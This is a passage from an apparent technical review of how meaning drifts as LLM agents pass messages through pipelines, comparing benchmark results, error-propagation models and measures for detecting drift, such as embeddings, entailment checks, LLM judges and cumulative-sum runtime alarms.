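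The real split can't be this clean, since more than half of GPT-5.4's runs had at least one large loss. But results do vary a lot between documents. In a separate test with five domains, GPT-5.4 ended at 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and at 59.9% on documents of about 10,000.

The same arithmetic applies within a single document. Fragile parts disappear early, as many quotations and percentages did in the library chains of Ghafouri and Ferrara, and the remaining parts are harder to damage. Average scores can't distinguish this explanation from the first, because both produce a curve that flattens. Scores from individual runs could help, because each document would decline at its own steady rate if only the documents differed, but the decline within each document would slow if its fragile parts were lost first.

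Repetition is a third reason. Most document sets have fewer than ten editing tasks, so the later round trips repeat earlier edits, and a repeated edit does less new damage. GPT-5.4 ended at 87.1% when it performed the same edit ten times, compared with 66.9% when it rotated through different edits. Paraphrase chains that settle into a cycle also lose little further meaning. However, repetition can't explain the whole gap, because the gap appears before any edit repeats. Every set has at least five tasks, and after five round trips GPT-5.4 scored 79.4%, whereas a constant rate would give 75%.

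Laban and colleagues extended some chains to 50 round trips, where GPT-5.4 ended at 58.7%. At the constant rate of loss, it would have ended at 5%. The loss slowed, but the score was still falling at the end.

The estimate $r^n$ is therefore pessimistic if $r$ is measured at the first step and later steps are no harder. In a pipeline, later steps are often harder. For example, a step that turns prose into a table may follow one that only fixes spelling. It would be safer to measure each type of step separately and multiply the results.

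### Why short tests mislead

Early results could be misleading, as in the rewriting chains of Perez and colleagues. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored nearly the same after one round trip, 91.5% and 91.1%, but GPT-5 ended at 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 at 64.1%.

A short test can help compare models. The three models with the best scores after one round trip also had the three best final scores, and the three worst stayed at the bottom. But a short test's estimate of how much a particular model will lose can be far off.

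A short test can also hide the effect of other choices. By default, Laban and colleagues included 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but irrelevant files with each document. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 percentage points after one round trip, but by 6.3 points after ten. The constant-rate model predicts a final difference of about 2 points. The effect of document size also grew, with each additional 1,000 tokens lowering the score by about 0.7 points at first and 3.6 points at the end.

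### Steady erosion and rare severe errors

An average loss of 5% per step could mean that every step damages 5% of the document, or that one step in ten damages half of it and the other nine cause no damage.

Most of the loss in DELEGATE-52 came from occasional large errors. Laban and colleagues counted a drop of at least ten points in one round trip as a critical error, and these errors accounted for 81% to 97% of the total loss, depending on the model. By the tenth round trip, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had at least one. In other round trips, the documents often came back nearly perfect. The better models still made small errors, but their critical errors came later and in fewer runs.

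Critical errors also seem to cluster. They occurred in 13.9% of GPT-5.4's first round trips. If every later round trip had carried the same independent risk, 78% of its runs would have contained one by the end, but only 55% did. This could be because some documents or tasks are much riskier than others, although the repeated edits probably contributed too.

The two patterns require different checks. With steady erosion, no single step looks bad, so a developer needs to compare each version with the source, not just with the previous version. A small sample is enough because almost any run will show the damage. With rare severe errors, a small sample is misleading, since someone who inspects one of GPT-5.4's first round trips has an 86% chance of finding no critical error. Checking every step is more useful in this case because it can catch most of the damage as it happens, while the pipeline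 can still go back to a good version.

This works only if the check can detect the damage. When the strongest models damage a text, they mostly replace correct content with incorrect content, and general similarity measures track such changes poorly. The size of a drop in the score also doesn't measure how serious the consequences are. Deleting "do not" from the battery message removes only two words but reverses the instruction. For a text with one crucial constraint, the small errors classed as minor in DELEGATE-52 could be the most harmful.

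### Replies and later models

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* responds to discussion of the researchers' paper and describes the study as a controlled test of how well models preserve information. AI-Radar's summary, *The Challenge of Reliability in Delegated AI Workflows*, adds that the findings aren't evidence that AI systems lack practical value, because deployed systems often add retrieval, verification and human oversight to the model.

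Laban and colleagues tested four OpenAI models with tools for reading files, writing files and running code. Final scores were about 6 points lower on average than without tools. But the setup was basic, and the models often rewrote files by hand when they could have changed them with code. GPT-4.1 used code for only 10% of its edits and GPT-5.4 for 45%. The conclusions are limited because the experiment didn't include a system that allows only targeted changes and checks each one, which might do much better.

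Published DELEGATE-52 scores seem to cover only the models in the original paper, the newest of which date from early 2026. Later models probably do better, since OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4, which is only 16 months newer. The closest results for recent models come from Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard, which includes a different benchmark that tracks how code quality degrades over 196 checkpoints. GPT-6 Astra solved about 16% of them by the strictest measure. The benchmark doesn't measure lost content, but the result suggests that long workflows remain difficult.

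### When later agents correct errors

Agents can also correct each other, which the constant-rate model does not account for. In *Hallucination Cascade*, chains of two or three models wrote in turn about general topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

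An agent can get rid of a doubtful claim by deleting it, which leaves fewer false claims in the text but may also remove true ones that the reader needed. The study followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35% of them, weakened 19%, made 7% worse and deleted another 11%. In 4% of cases, it distorted or removed a claim that had been correct.

Much of the improvement may come from the choice of models. The average scores show that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment and Llama-3-70B always went third, so the drop in scores along the chain also reflects a difference between models. A separate test with other orders helps distinguish the effect of position from the effect of the model. Chains that ended with Llama finished at 0.263 and 0.271, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 had averaged 0.418 when it went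 first, so it benefited from seeing earlier answers, but by less than the headline result suggests.

The paper describes the process with a formula that allows for both correction and new errors:

$$h_i = \alpha h_{i-1} + \delta$$

Here $h_i$ is the amount of error after agent $i$, $\alpha$ is the share of the earlier error that persists, and $\delta$ is the new error that each agent adds. If $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, the error eventually settles at $\delta/(1-\alpha)$. For example, if 70% of the errors persist at each step and every agent adds three new ones, the text ends up with about ten errors, whether it started with two or forty.

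This is more hopeful than $r^n$, but it depends on agents being able to recognize errors. In these chains, every agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, and the topics were ones that models learn about in training. An agent can use its own knowledge to correct the date of a Roman battle, but not to work out that Legal must approve the battery figure. For facts like that, $\alpha$ is close to 1 if the agent sees only the latest note, so errors accumulate.

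### How the arrangement of agents matters

Content loss depends more on the number of rewrites between the source and the last reader than on the number of agents. If eight agents rewrite a text one after another and each keeps 95% of the content it receives, 66% is left. If a coordinator instead gives the source directly to eight workers, who each handle one part in parallel, and then merges their results, each part is rewritten only twice and 90% is left.

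However, each worker is another place where something can go wrong. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* gives a simple bound for this. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers $n$ workers on separate subtasks, each with an independent probability $p$ of making an error. If nobody checks the results and a single error spoils the whole, the probability of failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n \le np$$

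If four parallel workers each have a 5% chance of error, the workflow fails 18.5% of the time. If a coordinator catches three quarters of the errors before merging, this falls to 4.9%. A chain of four steps with the same error rate and no checks would also fail 18.5% of the time, so the improvement comes from the check rather than from working in parallel.

The calculation assumes that the workers' errors are independent, which isn't true if the coordinator gives all of them the same wrong brief. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how an error spreads through a network of agents. In its early phase, the error spreads if

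$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \gamma$$

where $\beta$ is the rate at which agents adopt an error from those they hear from, $\gamma$ is the rate at which they drop one, and $\rho(A)$ is a measure of how strongly the network is connected. For a coordinator with two-way links to four workers, $\rho(A)$ is 2, so an error can spread even if agents adopt errors only a little more than half as readily as they drop them. In the experiments, errors quickly reached nearly all agents in systems with a central hub or dense connections, and built up more slowly in decentralized ones. A coordinator can therefore filter out its workers' errors and also pass its own on to everyone.

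*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of arrangements. The revised version covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, with the same total computing budget for single agents and teams. The table's third column gives the share of failed tasks relative to a single agent, calculated from the average success rates.

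| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Failures relative to one agent | "Error amplification" in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent workers, results joined without a check | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Workers with a central coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Agents that debate with each other | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Coordinator plus direct links between workers | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

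According to the revised paper, the figure of 17.2 estimates the extra computational work caused by coordination failures, and the ratio of failed tasks is about 1.1 to 1.3. People often repeat the figure as if independent agents made 17 times as many errors, which is impossible here because a single agent already failed on 53.4% of the tasks. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites the 17.2 alongside its own bound, but the two numbers can't measure the same thing, because the bound allows at most an $n$-fold increase and the teams in the main comparison had no more than four agents.

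Another well-known figure is that agents' views of the situation overlap by only 34% after ten interactions. Kim and colleagues cite this figure from an earlier paper by Kapoor and colleagues in their review of related work, and did not measure it themselves.

The effect of organizing agents into a team depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate questions, a team with a coordinator scored 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for one agent. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each move depends on the previous ones, a team with a coordinator scored 28.2%, compared with 56.8% for one agent, and independent workers scored 17.0%. Lost meaning may not be the main reason for these drops, because teams shared a fixed budget and used part of it on messages about steps that a single agent could simply carry out.

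The researchers also sorted the errors by type, which comes closer to measuring drift. Agents failed to use information established earlier in 24.1% of cases with independent workers and 8.3% with a coordinator. Coordination failures, which include misread messages, occurred in 1.8% of cases with a coordinator alone and 12.4% when the workers could also message each other directly. None of the arrangements was a plain chain, so the study can't show how a chain compares. For work that agents can divide, a coordinator that checks results seems a better starting point than a coordinator plus many direct links between workers, because each link is another place where an agent can misread a message.

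## Comparing a message with its source

A coordinator can filter out an error only if it can detect that a message's meaning has changed. Any method for detecting this change estimates $D$, the divergence in the formal definition of drift, but most estimate only part of it.

The simplest method is to search the message for the source's exact words, but this can miss paraphrases. In one *EAIR* scenario, agents revealed restricted company data to people not permitted to see it. An LLM judge found such leaks in 70 of 90 runs. A search for unique strings researchers had planted in the data found only 32 of the 70, because agents often reworded the information. A search for related phrases found 64, but someone had to write the list of phrases first.

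Six other measures are meant to compare meaning instead of exact wording. Three versions of the battery message show how the measures differ. The source is "Battery life may reach 15 hours in lab tests. Do not publish the figure until Legal approves it."

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Reworded | "In the lab, the battery may last as long as 15 hours. Until Legal signs off, keep that number out of anything we publish." |
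| Hedge removed | "Battery life reaches 15 hours in lab tests. Do not publish the figure until Legal approves it." |
| Ban weakened | "Battery life may reach 15 hours in lab tests. Ideally, Legal should see the figure before it goes out." |

A good measure should accept the reworded version and reject the other two. All scores given here for the battery message are illustrative.

### Embedding similarity

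The list of numbers that an embedding model produces for a text $x$, written $e(x)$, works like an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Texts about similar things get arrows that point in similar directions. The distance between the source $x_0$ and the message after $n$ hops, $x_n$, is

$$d(x_0, x_n) = 1 - \cos\big(e(x_0), e(x_n)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way, so identical texts have a distance of 0. The calculation takes little compute and needs only the two texts.

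The distance might be 0.12 for the reworded version, 0.02 for the one without the hedge and 0.08 for the one with the weakened ban. No threshold could then accept the harmless rewording and reject the other two, because the rewording is furthest from the source.

A denial can score as more similar to a statement than an emphatic agreement does. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) compared several sentences with "Global warming is real", using a widely used embedding model called MPNet. "Global warming is a hoax" had a cosine similarity of 0.81, while "There is no doubt that global warming is real" had 0.78.

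Hedges have little effect on cosine similarity either. Belem and colleagues had two models edit scientific findings to make them sound more or less certain while changing as little else as possible. Raising certainty typically took two word changes and lowering it took three or four, and the median cosine similarity stayed close to 1. Belem and colleagues took this as confirmation that the edits had preserved the rest of the meaning, but it also means that a pipeline monitor using cosine similarity would miss the change in certainty.

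One reason is that researchers have often defined similarity by topic. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) criticizes a common definition for leaving out negation. The problem is probably worse in longer texts, where one "not" is a smaller part of the whole. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a search that compared sentence pairs by cosine similarity missed a quarter of the ungrounded passages it judged. The paper links these misses to cosine similarity's weakness with negation inside a larger context. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists other small edits that a strict matching system should reject, such as swapping subject and object. For example, "Legal must approve the page for Marketing" and "Marketing must approve the page for Legal" use the same words but name different approvers.

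Retraining helps with negation. After Truong and colleagues retrained MPNet on negated and hedged sentences, the score for the "hoax" sentence dropped to 0.39 and the score for the "no doubt" sentence rose to 0.85. The model's average score on 56 general tasks fell only from 58.8 to 57.1. However, hedged sentences were labeled as matches for the plain ones in the training data, so the retrained model may be even less likely to detect a missing "may".

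### Entailment in both directions

A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Developers need to run it in both directions, because drift can make a message stronger or weaker than its source.

The version without the hedge entails the source, because if battery life reaches 15 hours, it may reach 15 hours, but the source doesn't entail that version. An NLI model might give a probability of 0.96 for the first direction and 0.35 for the second, so a developer who tested only whether the message entailed the source would accept this version. A developer who tested only whether the source entailed the message would accept a message that had lost most of its content, because the source entails whatever is left. The reworded version should score high in both directions.

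The ban is harder to test, because entailment applies to statements that can be true or false, and a command can't be either. A developer can first rewrite it as a statement, such as "Publishing the figure is forbidden until Legal approves it." The weakened version doesn't entail that statement.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) tested the value of checking both directions in mathematics, where a computer can prove whether one statement follows from another. Its benchmark has 2,183 English statements paired with formal versions, many of which contain a deliberate change of meaning. One theorem states that a continuous function on a suitable set has a highest point. The altered version states that for every point there is some point at least as high, which is trivially true because every point is as high as itself. The altered version is well-formed and provable, so checking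 for those two properties would not reveal the change.

One method compares a text with its formal version by generating test statements from the original and checking which of them imply the formal version and which follow from it. It scored 0.91 on F1, which combines the share of changes a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and where 1 is perfect. Testing only what follows from the formal version lowered the score to 0.80. With false alarms at about 3%, the full method caught 90% of the changes and an LLM judge caught 63%. A check that the formal version was well-formed caught 11%.

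No proof checker exists for ordinary handoff notes, so an NLI model has to estimate what one would prove. Testing both directions should still work better than testing one, because that advantage follows from the logic, but the detection rates will probably be different.

### Counting supported facts

Another approach splits a text into single facts and checks each one. There are two different shares to calculate:

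$$\text{support} = \frac{\text{message facts that the source supports}}{\text{all message facts}} \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{source facts that the message conveys}}{\text{all source facts}}$$

Support falls when an agent invents something, and coverage falls when it omits something. Mohamed and colleagues measured support in their translation chains, so a text reduced to one true sentence would have scored 100%. Ghafouri and Ferrara measured coverage in their library chains, so invented details would not have changed the score, however many there were.

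The result depends on how the software splits the text into facts. If it turns both "may reach 15 hours" and "reaches 15 hours" into "battery life is 15 hours", the version without the hedge scores 100% on both measures. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) requires every extracted claim to be true if the source is true and to keep the meaning it had in context, which rules out dropping the "may". The prompt in *TriQua* (2026) allows a fact to include qualifiers as well as a basic statement. It also has opinions recorded as facts about who holds them, so "critics found the film thrilling" doesn't become "the film is thrilling".

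Instructions cause a more basic problem. Both papers come from fact-checking, where a fact is something that can be verified as true or false, so "Do not publish the figure" doesn't count as a fact. A tool that follows this definition strictly would ignore the ban in the source and could then give the weakened version a perfect score for coverage. Developers who count facts in handoffs therefore also need to list requirements, such as "publication requires Legal's approval".

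### An unsupported claim passes through five agents

Cao and Dou applied embeddings, entailment and a count of added facts to the same chains in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, so their results show how far the measures agree. The claims came from a fact-checking dataset, and Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts them. Five agents handled each claim in turn, each seeing only the previous agent's text. Each had to write "a concise verified summary for the next agent" without receiving any evidence.

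The five models were small and open, with four to eight billion parameters. Cao and Dou ran a same-model chain for each, in which that model did all five steps. The mixed chain always used the models in the same order: Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite.

An NLI model compared every output with the original claim and sorted it into one of five classes. It checked for contradiction first.

| Class | Output entails original | Original entails output |
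|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | Contradiction probability of at least 0.65 | Not considered |
| Equivalent | At least 0.30 | At least 0.30 |
| Expanded | At least 0.30 | Below 0.30 |
| Contracted | Below 0.30 | At least 0.30 |
| Drifted or lost | Below 0.30 | Below 0.30 |

Cao and Dou chose these thresholds because they gave the highest accuracy on 145 outputs, which an LLM judge had labelled before a person corrected the labels. The entailment threshold is so lenient that, with the illustrative probabilities of 0.96 and 0.35, the battery message without its hedge would count as equivalent to the source. The equivalent class could therefore include many outputs that had lost a hedge.

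The measure of added detail is the share of factual units in an output that neither the original claim nor any available evidence supports. The software splits the output into units at sentence ends, semicolons, line breaks and joined clauses. It counts a unit as supported if the entailment probability is at least 0.50. Higher values are worse, unlike in the formula for counting facts, which measures support.

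| After agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model: equivalent | 74.7% | 68.9% | 65.8% | 64.0% | 62.7% |
| Same model: embedding distance | 0.062 | 0.080 | 0.091 | 0.098 | 0.104 |
| Same model: added detail | 0.207 | 0.258 | 0.285 | 0.301 | 0.311 |
| Mixed: equivalent | 93.5% | 90.3% | 79.3% | 41.6% | 31.3% |
| Mixed: embedding distance | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.057 | 0.143 | 0.194 |
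| Mixed: added detail | 0.060 | 0.071 | 0.148 | 0.466 | 0.590 |

In the same-model chains, about two thirds of the total loss occurred at the first agent. Comparing only the first agent's output with the last would have shown a fall of 12 points, but 37% of the final outputs no longer matched the original claim.

The embedding distance rose at every step, so it tracked the trend, but its size was much less informative. At the end of the mixed chain, the average cosine was still about 0.81, although fewer than a third of the outputs were equivalent to the original and 21% contradicted it. The cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" is also about 0.81, though Truong and colleagues used a different embedding model.

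The mixed chain's collapse doesn't show that mixing models is harmful, because most of the drop came at Mistral's step and the models always ran in the same order, so a model's effect can't be separated from that of its position. The models also seem to differ a lot on their own. Qwen kept 93.5% of claims equivalent at the first step, while the average for all five models was 74.7%, so the other four must have averaged about 70%.

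The word "verified" in the prompt may have increased the measured drift too. An agent told to verify a claim might deny it based on its own knowledge, and Cao and Dou note that contradicting an unsupported claim isn't necessarily an error. If an agent added "this has not been confirmed", that would probably count as an unsupported detail, because the original claim doesn't entail it.

### Provenance or copying

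Cao and Dou then repeated the chains with a structured record in place of plain text. The record contained the claim, its support status, its source, any evidence, and its transmission history. Each agent had to return the claim in one field and the provenance in others. After five agents, 97.0% of outputs in the same-model chains and 95.7% in the mixed chain were equivalent to the original. The final embedding distances were 0.006 and 0.007.

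Much of this gain probably comes from copying. The paper lists "the claim" as part of the record but doesn't specify whether this is always the original wording or the previous agent's version. Either way, an agent can copy a field more easily than a passage it has been told to summarize. When given records, the first three agents in the mixed chain hardly rewrote the claim. Every output was equivalent to the original, and the average embedding distance rounded to 0.000, compared with 0.057 after the same three agents with plain text.

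The record also has a separate status field where agents can put doubts about a claim. A warning that counted as added detail in a plain summary could go there instead, and the measure wouldn't count it.

A chain with a claim field but no provenance would help separate these explanations. Cao and Dou didn't run one, and they leave the effect of individual components to future work. The format is still useful, because copying is a good way to preserve a short claim, but the experiment doesn't show that agents treat a claim more carefully when they know where it came from.

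The agents also didn't have to keep the provenance intact themselves. Mistral returned complete provenance in only 64.6% of cases, but Granite, the next agent, did so in 99.9%. The check compared each agent's output with what that agent had received, so Granite's score doesn't mean the provenance survived Mistral's step. Developers who want to keep provenance should have ordinary software store it and pass it to each agent.

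### Questions answered from the message alone

A developer can measure what a reader can learn from a message by writing questions whose answers are in the source, giving a model only the message, and counting the correct answers. *ContinuityBench* (2026) uses this method to test whether context survives when a service switches to another provider's model. It places distinctive facts early in a conversation, such as invented names, specific dates and unusual preferences, and tests recall of them after the switch. Because the names are invented, a model can't answer from general knowledge.

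For the battery message, there could be four questions:

- How long might the battery last?
- Where does the figure come from?
- Does the message present 15 hours as possible or as established?
- May the product page include the figure today, before Legal has replied?

A reader of the reworded version should answer all four questions correctly. A reader of the version without the hedge would get the third wrong, and a reader of the version with the weakened ban would probably get the fourth wrong. If the test had only the first two questions, readers of all three versions would get full marks.

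This measure misses any information the questions don't cover. Distinctive planted facts may also survive better than hedges, as the city's name did in the library chains, so a pipeline could score very well on names and dates and still present every guess as a fact. Offering readers "the message does not say" as an answer, as the graders of the relay notes did, discourages guessing.

If the reader is a strong model, it might work out a vague condition that the next agent in the pipeline would miss. A reader with the same model, role and instructions as that agent gives answers closer to the agent's actual reading, written $\hat{\phi}$ in the formal definition. Its answer to the question about the product page could even reveal that the agent had taken "figure" to mean a chart.

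### LLM judges

An LLM judge reads the source and the message with a question or a list of criteria, then returns a verdict and usually an explanation. If asked only to rate how similar each battery message is to its source from 0 to 100, it might give 97 to the reworded version, 93 to the one without the hedge and 80 to the one with the weakened ban, scores that all seem acceptable. A judge asked whether the claim has become more certain and whether the message still forbids publication is more likely to find both changes.

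The judge in *EAIR* scored eight handoffs on five separate criteria of this kind and had to support each verdict with an exact quotation from the message. Because the judge checked every handoff and not only the final email, the researchers could trace wrong approval statuses back to the step where they began, most often the customer database.

An exact quotation from the message makes it easier to check an invented detail. It helps less with an omission, because the missing words aren't in the message, so it would make sense to require a quotation from the source too.

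Even people can find it hard to recognize when a rewording is harmless. Three members of Belem and colleagues' team labelled 150 pairs of sentences by whether certainty had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Their agreement, corrected for chance and with 1 as the maximum, was 0.74 for pairs with a deliberate change but only 0.22 for pairs meant to be equally certain. Agreement statistics tend to fall when nearly all the correct answers are the same, which may explain part of the gap. Still, any judge of certainty, including the pairwise one that Belem and colleagues built, is likely to raise some false alarms.

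### How general measures compare with specific ones

Laban and colleagues tested whether general measures could replace the 52 specialized scoring programs in DELEGATE-52. They took 9,851 documents that models had edited and restored, and compared each with its original using character and word overlap, embeddings and LLM judges. They calculated how well each method's ranking of the documents matched the specialized programs' ranking.

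Among the general methods, GPT-5.4 as a judge came closest to the specialized ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.634. Easy cases account for part of this, because any method can detect that a document has lost half its text. Among roughly 4,600 documents whose length had changed by no more than 20%, the correlation fell to 0.474, which means the judge accounted for only about 22% of the variation in the specialized ranking. Simple measures of overlap reached about 0.40, only slightly worse than the judge, which cost around $4 per 1,000 comparisons.

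Measures of overlap often gave low scores to documents with harmless changes in wording, while embeddings and LLM judges gave high scores to damaged documents that still looked similar to the original. The second error is more dangerous for a developer who wants to catch drift.

The paper's "at most 25%" figure applies to the documents of similar length, and on the full sample the judge captured about 40%. The comparison also treats the specialized programs as correct, so any mistakes they make count against the other methods. The judge had to sum up a document of several thousand tokens in one number. Answering a specific question about a two-sentence note is much easier, so this result isn't a reason to reject LLM judges for short handoffs.

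### Comparing typed fields

A program for handoffs could parse the battery message into fields and compare them one by one, as the DELEGATE-52 programs do with documents.

| Field | Source and reworded version | Hedge removed | Ban weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 15 hours | 15 hours | 15 hours |
| Evidence | Lab tests | Lab tests | Lab tests |
| Certainty | Possible | Established | Possible |
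| Publishing the figure | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Condition | Legal approves | Legal approves | None; Legal should ideally see it |

The output is a list of the fields that changed, which is more useful to a developer than a score of 0.93. Sun and colleagues' four fields for constraints work in a similar way. But the comparison can't detect a change in anything that has no field, and a parsing error can look like drift or hide it. Laban and colleagues tested their programs by deleting parts of documents and checking that the scores fell in proportion. They still expect a program to miss some errors in aspects of a document that it doesn't capture.

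*IDRAAK* (Ahir, 2026) applies this approach to engineering requirements, where translation might change "shall respond within 50 milliseconds" to "should respond within 50 microseconds". Software compares two requirements field by field and assigns each difference to one of 15 types. The fields include the actor, the action, numbers with their units, conditions, exceptions, and whether the requirement is mandatory, recommended, permitted, optional or forbidden. The software treats equal quantities in different units as the same.

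These fields would work for the ban in the battery message but not for the hedge. The list has levels of obligation but not of certainty, so a parser might well classify "may reach 15 hours" as a permission.

### One prompt and eight agents

Ahir also tested whether a more complicated system detects drift better. The test set had 890 computer-generated variants of 300 requirements. Of these variants, 748 changed the meaning and 142 were harmless paraphrases. All the methods with a language model used GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model.

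Because 84% of the variants had changed, a detector that always answered "drift" would have an F1 score of 0.91. The table therefore also includes the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for a detector no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

| Method | F1 | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Fields extracted and compared by fixed rules | 0.898 | 0.474 |
| Fields extracted by rules and a model, compared by rules | 0.918 | 0.501 |
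| One prompt with six examples | 0.983 | 0.888 |
| One prompt with the field differences added | 0.926 | 0.411 |
| Eight agents, using fixed rules | 0.898 | 0.474 |

The single prompt was clearly the best. It contained both requirements and six worked examples, one of a harmless paraphrase and one of each of five types of change. It caught more than 91% of each type of change, while the fixed rules caught 95% of reversed meanings but only 55% of swapped names. Adding the field differences to the prompt seems to have made it worse, but that comparison isn't reliable because about 200 of those cases hit a usage limit and were checked with the fixed rules instead.

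The eight-agent system divides the work into steps such as extraction, alignment, criticism and a final verdict. Its results are identical to those of the simple rule-based comparison when fixed rules replace the language model. Ahir reports no scores for the version in which a language model runs the agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether eight agents are better than one prompt. Ahir's general conclusion that added complexity doesn't necessarily help is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from the other methods.

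The test also favoured the prompt, because the prompt's examples covered several of the changes that the software had generated. On a separate set of ordinary sentences with similar words but often different meanings, the prompt's coefficient fell to 0.451, and adding the field differences raised it only to 0.459. The fixed rules found almost nothing there, because most of those sentences contain no units, limits or obligations.

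A third test shows why it matters how "unchanged" is defined. It used pairs from an entailment dataset and counted a pair as unchanged if the first sentence entailed the second. By this standard, the prompt wrongly flagged 343 of the 700 pairs as changed. But a sentence can entail another that leaves out half its content, so many of those flags may have been right.

### Choosing a measure

No single measure covers all five changes to the battery message from the beginning.

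| Change | Suitable measure | Reference it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detail lost | Coverage of source facts, or questions answered from the message | A list of facts or questions with answers, drawn from the source |
| Detail added | Entailment from the source to each fact in the message | The source and any evidence the agents found later |
| Claim made more certain | An LLM judge that compares only certainty | The original sentence, with its hedges and attribution |
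| Constraint weakened | Typed fields, plus a question about whether the forbidden action is allowed | The original constraint, parsed and checked by someone who understands it |
| Word taken in another sense | Questions put to the receiving agent | The sender's intended meaning |

Embedding distance can't reliably detect any of these changes in a single message, so it isn't in the table. It can still show that a text has moved to a different topic, or that a pipeline's messages are further from their sources this month than last. It takes little compute and needs only the source text for comparison.

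Comparing a message with its source cannot detect drift when the text is unchanged but the receiving agent understands a word in a different sense. The embedding distance is 0, each text entails the other, and every field matches. To detect the drift, a developer has to question the receiving agent.

The source alone is an incomplete reference once agents have done some work. Suppose an agent contacts Legal, gets approval, and writes, "Legal has approved the figure, so the page can include it." This message is correct, but it differs from the source in the same way a serious error would. A measure can distinguish the two only if its reference includes Legal's reply.

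## Catching drift while a pipeline is running

A check on a running pipeline has to finish before the next agent acts on the message. It usually has no correct answer to compare the message with, because producing that answer is the pipeline's job. It can use the source, the messages so far and the record, but not the run's outcome. Sun and colleagues found that constraints can weaken well before any agent takes a forbidden action, so a check that watches only for such actions would often catch the drift too late.

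*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to monitor the pipeline as it runs. After every step, the model reads the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm that names the faulty step and the agent responsible.

### Choosing what to compare with

The easiest reference is the previous message. Suppose three agents in turn reword the ban from the battery message:

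1. "Do not publish the figure until Legal approves it."
2. "Get Legal's approval before publishing the figure."
3. "Legal should look at the figure before publication."
4. "Legal will look at the figure around publication."

A threshold loose enough to allow ordinary rewording might accept each of these changes, even though the last message no longer forbids anything. Comparing each message with the source would reveal the loss, but it would also flag Legal's approval when it arrives, along with every correction and new instruction.

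A better reference is the source plus any changes made by people authorized to make them. Software can update the reference when the record contains Legal's reply or a new request from the user. It should never update the reference from an agent's summary, because the reference would then drift along with the messages.

| Each message compared with | Likely to miss | Likely to flag wrongly |
|---|---|---|
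| The previous message | A requirement that weakens a little at every hop | Extensive but faithful rewrites |
| The source | Errors in what agents learned later | Approvals, corrections and new instructions |
| The source plus authorized changes | Errors in the updated reference | Legitimate changes that nobody recorded |

*When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) proposes a similar step called state folding, which combines a user's original request and later edits into one statement of what the user wants now. Plans and conclusions based on an outdated request can remain in a summary and still look consistent, so removing the request alone isn't enough. Two existing tools for managing an agent's history did not reliably restore the performance agents lost when users changed their minds.

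### Adding up small changes

A cumulative-sum alarm, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, can detect a series of changes that are each too small to notice. Let $x_n$ be the measured change at hop $n$ and $k$ an allowance for ordinary variation. The running total starts at $S_0 = 0$ and then follows

$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + x_n - k)$$

The alarm goes off when $S_n$ exceeds a limit. With an allowance of 0.03 and a limit of 0.05, five handoffs might look like this:

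| Hop | Score $x_n$ | Score minus allowance | Running total $S_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The total exceeds the limit at the fifth hop. If ordinary handoffs sometimes score 0.08, none of these scores would look unusual on its own.

The total measures how much the text has changed from hop to hop, which can differ from how far it has moved from the source. If a chain alternates between two good paraphrases and each change scores 0.05, the alarm goes off at the third hop even though the meaning is intact. Deleting a hedge does change the meaning, but it might score 0.02, which is below the allowance and adds nothing to the total.

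*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested this kind of alarm on live agents. A small network, fitted only on healthy runs, predicted measurements of the next step, such as the content of its text and its tool calls, and the alarm added up the prediction errors. It caught 66% to 86% of abrupt goal changes in four of the five sets of runs that contained them, but it missed slow goal drift. Adding up errors was supposed to help with slow drift, but if each step is easy to predict from the steps before it, there is little error to add up.

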